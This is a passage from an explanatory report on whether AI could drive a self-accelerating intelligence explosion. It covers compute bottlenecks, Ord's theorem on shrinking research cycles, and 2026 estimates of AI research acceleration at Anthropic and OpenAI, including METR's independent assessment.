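The historical estimate is fragile because it depends on figures for past automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained by querying ChatGPT. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the estimated gap would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The forecasts also depend on how soon automation arrives. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts that AI will take over the remaining tasks much earlier, and that growth will therefore reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

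A permanent weak link may also take a long time to slow growth noticeably. In the slower simulation, growth eventually falls to a low rate if people must always do 3% of tasks. But for the first 75 years, that path is practically indistinguishable from one in which machines eventually do everything.

### Computing power for experiments

In AI research, computing power for experiments is the input most likely to fall behind. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it. If AI systems proposed a thousand times as many methods but a company had the same number of chips, most of the proposals would have to wait to be tested.

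In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) add this constraint to the equation for AI research, assuming that hardware is fixed and AI replaces human researchers completely. If researchers and computing power are substitutes, p is 1 + λ − β, as before, which is 1.3 when λ = 1 and β = 0.7. If σ is 1, only part of λ counts, because computing power accounts for the rest of research effort. With the same values and a weight of two thirds on computing power, p is then 0.63. If σ is below 1, computing power eventually limits effort, and p falls toward 1 − β, or 0.3.

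To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how much more computing power per researcher the companies used as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They estimated σ at 2.58. This estimate implies that researchers and computing power are strong substitutes, since halving the relative price of computing would lead a company to use about six times as much per researcher.

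They then counted experiments instead of calculations. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the training run of a company's best model, experiments need more computing as models grow. They therefore divided research computing by the computing used to train that model. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

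Both estimates come from the same history, in which companies shifted spending toward computing. Single calculations became cheaper relative to pay, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. The price of calculations therefore suggests that companies were buying more of something that had become cheap, while the price of experiments suggests that they were paying more for something they could not do without.

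The data are not good enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research computing from only one company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, which suggests that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs. If the true ratio was not a third but stayed constant, the results would not change, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The first result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices. When they used another method, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

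The bottleneck could also change how the earlier estimates of returns to research apply. Ho and Whitfill consider a case with σ = 1 in which computing accounts for two thirds of research effort. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the returns from adding AI researchers then fall to about a third of their previous value, which puts them below 1. Tadepalli's model, in which both conditions for acceleration held 49% of the time, does not account for this bottleneck because it leaves out computing for experiments.

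### Ways around the computing bottleneck

Researchers could learn more from smaller experiments. If tests on models a thousandth of the frontier size predict what works at full size, a company can run 1,000 times as many tests with the same chips. But this is a one-time gain, and it leaves Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion unchanged. To keep the loop accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but that small tests may reveal little about much larger models.

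Better researchers could also waste fewer experiments by predicting which ideas will fail or by designing one test to answer several questions. This is a good reason to expect σ to be above zero, but it does not show that σ is above 1.

Another reply, from Eth and Davidson, is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that the same chips can run, neither input falls behind, and the exponent p is 1 + λ − β whatever the value of σ. In their second measure, Whitfill and Wu assume that the number of experiments doesn't rise this way, because a company uses its more efficient algorithms to train a more capable model, and experiments have to match that model's capability. The disagreement is mainly about whether experiments at a fixed level of capability, which do need less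 compute as algorithms improve, can keep producing improvements at the frontier.

A bottleneck also allows a large temporary speed-up if σ is only slightly below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast with no extra hardware. At a σ of 0.5, with equal weights on researchers and computing power, the limit would be a factor of two. A small error in σ can therefore change the limit a great deal. Historical data cover much smaller changes in the ratio of researchers to chips than full automation would bring.

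### Growth spurts

A bottleneck within the algorithms can cause the growth spurts mentioned earlier. When a system relies on two processes, Cunningham and colleagues add up their computing costs:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is overall efficiency. Suppose AI can improve only the second process, which uses 99% of the computing at first. If A starts at 1, then A₁ is 100 and A can never exceed 100, however large A₂ becomes. The table shows how growth changes as A rises toward that limit if research effort is proportional to A, λ is 1 and β is 0.3.

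| Overall efficiency (A) | Efficiency of the process AI improves (A₂) | Growth rate of A compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 35 | 54 | 7.0 |
| 90 | 900 | 1.2 |
| 99 | 9,900 | 0.06 |

Growth becomes seven times as fast and then almost stops, although the second process keeps improving. Early in the spurt, an observer would see AI making AI research faster and faster, as in an intelligence explosion. A 35-fold gain could still have large consequences.

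The computing used to train models can impose a similar ceiling. Earlier evidence showed that some algorithms bring large gains only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which AI capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computing. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. However, researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because computing budgets were growing. With a fixed budget, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

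### Data, checking and judgement

Models also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Developers have reduced their dependence on internet data in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, automating the search for algorithms would speed up a smaller part of AI progress, unless AI could also produce the data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering internet text gives a one-time boost, but AI could help build the exercises that models train on later.

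Some research decisions are also hard to check. For instance, researchers may need a long and expensive training run to learn whether a new model design works. Even where checking is easy, AI systems can stop finding improvements. METR tested them on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. The AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human improvements cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed, but the returns to further spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' result came from a single run, so it is weak evidence of a general limit.

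Research judgement may not stay a human task. Cunningham and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

### Lambert's case against a runaway

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) combines several of these bottlenecks into an argument against an intelligence explosion. He accepts that AI already speeds up AI research, but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. He says runaway progress would need a loop that runs without outside help, improvements that get larger with each generation, and friction that does not build up. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

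One source of friction is that AI is best at improving a single score. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He also recalls that AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he worked.

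Using many AI agents at once is also difficult. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to reach a similar limit. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. People decide which projects get computing power, and companies are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of it to an AI system working alone.

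Friction of this kind would prevent a runaway only if it grew as AI improved. If half of all AI work were always wasted, growth would be slower, but p would be the same and the loop could still accelerate. Lambert expects waste and repetition to grow as companies add more agents, but he has no measurements of how fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* assumes that better technology can raise the limit on useful parallel work, so the outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises. Estimates of λ based on human research already include some duplicated effort, though copies of one model may duplicate one another's work more than people do.

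## The time each cycle takes

Bottlenecks limit how much an AI research loop gains from each improvement. The loop's pace also depends on its generation time, the time it takes to go around once. If each cycle doubles the efficiency of a laboratory's AI, a laboratory with one-month cycles will make its AI about 17 million times as efficient in two years, while a laboratory with one-year cycles will make its AI four times as efficient. Generation times can also shrink as technology improves, and whether a singularity occurs depends on how far they shrink.

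### Cycles that keep getting shorter

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) considered what would happen if AI systems took over the research behind faster computers. In Ord's simplified version of the model, computer speed first doubles in two years. The AI researchers run on these computers, so they then work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the following one takes three, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the model has a singularity at the end of year 4.

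Growth is less abrupt in Solomonoff's own equations, because they include the cost of the AI researchers. In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of researchers, human and artificial, so adding an AI workforce as large as the human one would cut the halving time to two years. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting prices, AI with a tenth of the capacity of the whole human computer science community, the workforce would become infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it would take a little over 21 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought it very likely that the research community could grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years.

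The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) had told a similar story in an essay, but explained on a mailing list that he had meant it only as an illustration. He saw no reason to assume that an eighteen-month doubling time would continue forever. He also pointed out that the story included gains in speed but not in intelligence.

A singularity can occur even if each generation is less than twice as fast as the last. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers that produce the knowledge for building faster computers. In the model, growth was exponential when speed was proportional to knowledge, but there was a singularity when speed was proportional to knowledge squared. The table puts the question in terms of generations, the first of which takes two years.

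| Speed of the nth generation compared with the first | Length of the first four generations (years) | Total time for 10 generations (years) | Total time for 1,000 | Total time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n times | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | 5.9 | 15.0 | infinite |
| n² times | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubles each time | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) found that the threshold for a singularity lies only slightly above the top row. Speed-ups of n log n and n log n log log n are both too small, but raising the last factor in either expression to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

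### Acceleration without a singularity

The same kind of sum applies to smooth growth if we divide it into doublings. Under the equation dA/dt = kA log A, growth keeps accelerating but A is finite at every date. With k = 0.1 and A starting at 2, the first four doublings take 6.9, 4.1, 2.9 and 2.2 years. On the earlier hyperbola with p = 1.5, which reaches infinity in year 20, the first four take 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 and 2.1 years. With noisy data, nobody could tell the two curves apart over these four doublings. But the twentieth doubling takes six months under the A log A equation and three days on the hyperbola.

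Ord gives a general test for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A). Each small rise in A takes a time proportional to 1/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

This total is finite for A^1.5 and infinite for A log A.

A log A growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Ord considers this a narrow case, since duplicated work or harder research could easily change the growth pattern. However, acceleration without a singularity becomes the normal case once the model includes the time each cycle takes.

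### Steps of fixed length

Real feedback loops have a delay, but a differential equation assumes that every gain feeds back immediately. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the noise grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel that distance. These steps are short enough that a smooth curve describes the growth well enough. In AI, however, a better training method may not speed up research until a new model is ready, months later.

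For ordinary compound interest, the length of each cycle makes little difference. A 10% rate yields 10% a year if the bank pays interest annually and 10.5% if it pays continuously. For faster kinds of growth, the length of each cycle can determine whether a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. If A starts at 1 and dA/dt = A², with time in years, A reaches infinity at the end of the first year. If A instead rises by A² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It is about 11 trillion after six years, and it remains finite after any number of years.

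If each step takes a fixed time, the total stays finite at any given date, however large the gains, because only a finite number of steps have been completed and each has added a finite amount. The same holds if the steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

### Ord's theorem

Ord's theorem covers steps of any length. It shows that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the step lengths have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit.

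If the step lengths have no finite sum, only finitely many steps happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never exceeds its starting level plus that total, however many steps there are. If the step lengths have a finite sum but the gains do not, infinitely many steps happen before a certain date, and A passes every finite level by then.

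Big gains therefore cannot compensate for cycles that shrink too slowly. If a loop's cycles last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A, A soon becomes enormous. But there is no singularity, because the cycle times add up to infinity. If instead the nth cycle lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, then A rises by only about 14 over the first million cycles. But the cycle times now add up to about 101 years, and A becomes infinite at that point.

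Doubling time, which is easily confused with generation time, can fall while generation time stays the same. If yearly cycles multiply A by 2, then by 4, then by 16, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to six and then to three, but each cycle still takes a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of software task AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, once doubled every seven months and by mid-2026 doubled roughly every four. This is good evidence that progress has sped up, but it does not show that AI companies have shortened their development cycles, so it cannot show that growth is heading for a singularity.

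### When cycles stop shrinking

Suppose that each cycle doubles A and that cycles shrink from 12 months to six and then to three, but can't get any shorter.

| Cycle | Length (months) | Total time (months) | A at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 24 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 27 | 32 |

If the cycles had kept halving, A would have become infinite in month 24. Instead, it is 16 then and growing exponentially, doubling every three months. After five years it reaches about 65,000, compared with 32 if every cycle had taken 12 months.

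Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through similar phases. AI improves exponentially while people do all the research. As AI systems take over more of it, cycles get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. When cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new exponential at a much higher rate. Eventually AI approaches some ceiling and the curve levels off.

The fast exponential phase requires a strong assumption, that every cycle raises A by the same percentage. If AI systems do all the research and cycles have a fixed length, the percentage gain per cycle in Jones's equation is proportional to A^(λ−β), which is constant only when λ equals β. If λ is larger, growth keeps accelerating even after cycles stop getting shorter, though without a singularity. If β is larger, growth slows well before AI reaches a ceiling.

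Burtsev's model also includes a delay before an improvement in AI speeds up further research. More money or computing power can speed up the work within each cycle, but the delay still limits how fast improvements can amplify one another. With a reproduction number of 1.4, an extra gain in capability can grow by at most a factor of 1.4 per delay. This limits its growth to about twofold a year with the half-year delay Burtsev assumes, or 57-fold a year with a one-month delay.

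### How long real cycles take

The loops that could speed up AI research take very different amounts of time per cycle. In Ord's examples, improving the software that connects a model to its tools takes seconds, while developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it many times a day, but this doesn't change the underlying model.

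Training a leading model takes months. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had grown longer by about 40% a year since 2020. On this trend, they would reach the longest worthwhile duration, about nine months, around 2027.

Very long training runs are wasteful because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. In the simple model of Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, the best length is the inverse of the rate of improvement. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times as cost-effective, the combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year. The best length is then 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the formula would give about one month. Training runs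 have been getting longer, but faster progress would give companies a strong reason to shorten them.

Training is only part of the cycle. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement, although a company can use the model in its own research before then. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the gap between releases of frontier models at about one to two years in early 2025. The investor Tomasz Tunguz combined figures for the major laboratories and found a median gap of about 3.5 months between large advances at the frontier since November 2025. A single company's cycle may be longer, because the laboratories take turns making these advances. Tunguz also found that the rate of releases was flat over this period, so there was no sign of cycles getting steadily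 shorter.

Hardware cycles are slower. TSMC's N2 manufacturing process followed N3E by two years, and Nvidia launched its last three generations of AI chips in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Larger computing clusters also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. At its recent growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink as the technology advances, but in this loop it grows.

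The total supply of computing can still grow quickly because many building projects overlap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. This doubling time does not mean that anyone can plan and build a chip factory in nine months.

### Whether training time would prevent an explosion

Eth and Davidson conclude that the time needed to train new models would probably delay a software-driven explosion but not prevent it. A company can use better algorithms to train a more capable model, to finish training sooner, or to do some of both. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the company might cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable.

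If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months. If each run is 25% shorter, they fit into eight months. These series meet Ord's condition on cycle times, but only because the runs can become arbitrarily short. With 25% reductions, the tenth run takes less than five days and the twentieth about six hours. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum. If that minimum were one week, a company making 25% reductions could still complete eight runs in a little over seven months and then one every week.

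Making training runs shorter also uses up efficiency gains that could have produced better AI researchers. Forethought estimated how much this would slow the acceleration. In its central case, software efficiency has to double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. When retraining is included, efficiency has to double a sixth time so that training also takes half as long. The feedback exponent p falls from 1.2 to about 1.17, and progress still accelerates. In an extreme case where one doubling would be enough without retraining, two are needed with it, and p falls from 2 to 1.5.

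The delay is longer if AI takes over the research before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, the model reaches its singularity after 5 months if new algorithms take effect at once, after 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and after 16 months if it lasts 100 days. The simulation sets no minimum length for training, so its later stages are too fast. But it also leaves out improvements that could shorten the delay because they don't require retraining, such as better tools and ways to run the same model more cheaply. Eth and Davidson consider it an open question whether progress would still accelerate, since shortening the runs might use up too much of the efficiency gain.

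### Fast growth and short records

Progress could become very fast even if a minimum cycle time rules out a singularity. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then never speeds it up again. The growth curve keeps its old shape, but each year brings as much progress as ten years would have brought at the old pace. A government that needs several years to pass and enforce a law would face much the same practical problem whether or not the curve ever reached infinity.

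A short record of growth is not enough to tell whether a singularity lies ahead, even if the elasticity has been above 1 throughout, because cycles may later stop getting shorter. Ord therefore recommends also looking at how quickly, and how far, developers can reduce the generation time. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report this time, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns from tasks with checkable answers.

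## How strong the AI research loop is in 2026

By late 2026, researchers had tried to measure the AI research loop in two ways. Some estimated the strength of each link in the loop and multiplied the results. Others checked whether AI progress had sped up and how much of the change came from AI. The two methods can give different results, because AI can speed up research a lot while the loop is still too weak to sustain the acceleration by itself.

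### A threshold of 15%

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made an explicit estimate of the loop's strength. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. One point is a small step, such as the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the higher-scoring Opus 4.8.

The returns to research, λ/β, come out at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips behind it. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. Across past models, the ECI score rose by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (2.72), or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute does. The remaining link, u, is the proportional rise in research effort from a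 model that scores one point more. Acceleration sustains itself if

1 × 6.5 × u > 1

so u must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

At exactly that value, a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15%, which eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient, which adds another point. If u is 9%, the first point leads to another 0.56 of a point, then 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, until the loop dies out with a total gain of about 2.3 points.

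Cunningham and colleagues derive the 9% from Anthropic's own reports. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

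If u has risen recently, it could now be higher than its average over the 16 points. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, u would now be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think u is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They also have almost no direct evidence for u, which makes it the least certain number in the calculation. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only labor, which is one input to research. Suppose labor has a weight of one third and computing power two thirds, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. A fourfold gain in labor then raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and u falls to about 3%.

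The returns to research are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows the threshold for each estimate, assuming research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Threshold for u |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
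| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the returns. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing one growth rate by the other also works only while progress is steady, so the method becomes less reliable when AI starts to change the pace.

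A company's research budget can be used to estimate u without surveys. If the company spends sensibly, the weight of AI labor in its research should roughly match AI labor's share of research costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work implying that one ECI point is worth about 15–30% more AI labor. At the top of that range, u reaches 15% only if AI labor takes up half of all research spending. At the bottom, u would fall just short of 15% even if AI labor took up the whole budget. There are no public data on the actual share. It was probably small before coding agents spread, so u could rise as companies shift spending towards AI labor, even if the improvements from one model to the next got no bigger.

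### Code output and research progress

The fourfold figure is weak evidence because people judge their own speed badly. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found little evidence in it about risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

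Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR argued that an eightfold rise in code still implies that Anthropic's researchers had become more than twice as productive. His argument depends on how well extra code can substitute for researchers' other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If coding has a weight of one half and the elasticity of substitution is 1, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. If the two kinds of work are strict complements, each result needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double the number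 of results. Useful code would also double, and the rest of the eightfold rise would be waste. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. One reader replied that easier coding let people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar changes. By the company's measurements, it had built an automated "research intern" by September, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began tracking the number in January 2025. Some teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents handled much of that work.

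OpenAI also ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this ratio measures running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to the count. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

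In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings for this estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend, in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

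But Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude had taken over 26% of what people used to do and finished it instantly, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast, plus any gain from Claude's help with the other 74%. The gain could be smaller if much of the 26% is work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

Counting discoveries avoids some of these problems, because a discovery is a finished result. In an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the discovery rate. Algorithms matter most for the loop, because AI could find software flaws or prove theorems much faster than people without making the next AI system any easier to build.

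### Whether capabilities have sped up

If AI is speeding up AI research by enough to matter, capabilities should eventually improve faster. They sped up once already, before coding agents were very useful. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. Growth in METR's task-length measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A new training method is a more likely cause than feedback, so the pace can nearly double without a strong loop.

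(The two measures use different scales. A steady rise in ECI goes with exponential growth in task length, so Epoch AI takes the logarithm of task length before testing for acceleration. A doubled pace on the ECI is therefore a doubled growth rate, and not just a larger yearly gain.)

Since then the task-length measure has become harder to use. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The trend also depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty range was 2.3 times the central estimate, so two such measurements a few months apart could easily show a false acceleration or hide a real one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure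 as they improve.

Public benchmarks also leave out the models that companies use internally before release. In August 2026, METR began reviewing Anthropic's internal performance data on such models, but it did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees.

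The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
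| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Anthropic's models are also approaching the highest possible scores on its benchmarks.

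*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart in several ways. A single steeper line fits the points, but a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate, fits about as well. METR rejects the idea that a jump alone explains the data. If there was a jump, though, less of the year's progress comes from a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos and no other change, and that the unreleased models rule this out. The case for a continuing acceleration therefore depends heavily on a few models that outsiders cannot test.

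It also depends on evidence that outsiders cannot read. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are close to the numbers Cunningham and colleagues need. METR told readers what kind of evidence was missing and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

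METR has some independence. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies it studies, though they supply access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

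Anthropic's own statements had been a little lower. In August it wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

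### Better AI or more spending

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Two of the eleven researchers it quotes named hiring as the largest factor or one of the two largest. Another preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

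Even if the 80% figure is right, it does not measure the strength of the loop. AI's contribution to research can grow because the models improve or because the company runs many more of them. Only the first counts fully towards self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition needs no growth in hardware. Companies have been running more. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures that use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Part of the growth is a response to better models, since companies would not pay to run so many agents if they weren't useful. But with a fixed amount of hardware, a company can shift computing power from other uses to its agents only until there is none left to shift.

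At monthly doubling, that point is close. dprkay reads OpenAI's chart as showing that, by mid-August, the top tenth of the company's researchers by AI use were each using at least $7,500 of AI a day at list price. If the real cost is a tenth of that, it comes to about $190,000 over a working year, comparable to a salary. Four more doublings would bring it to $3 million. Either the growth must slow, or the agents must become valuable enough to justify costing far more than the people who direct them.

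Revenue can drive the slower loop through the economy by paying for more hardware. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd attributes much of this apparently superexponential growth to the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

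### What twice the pace implies

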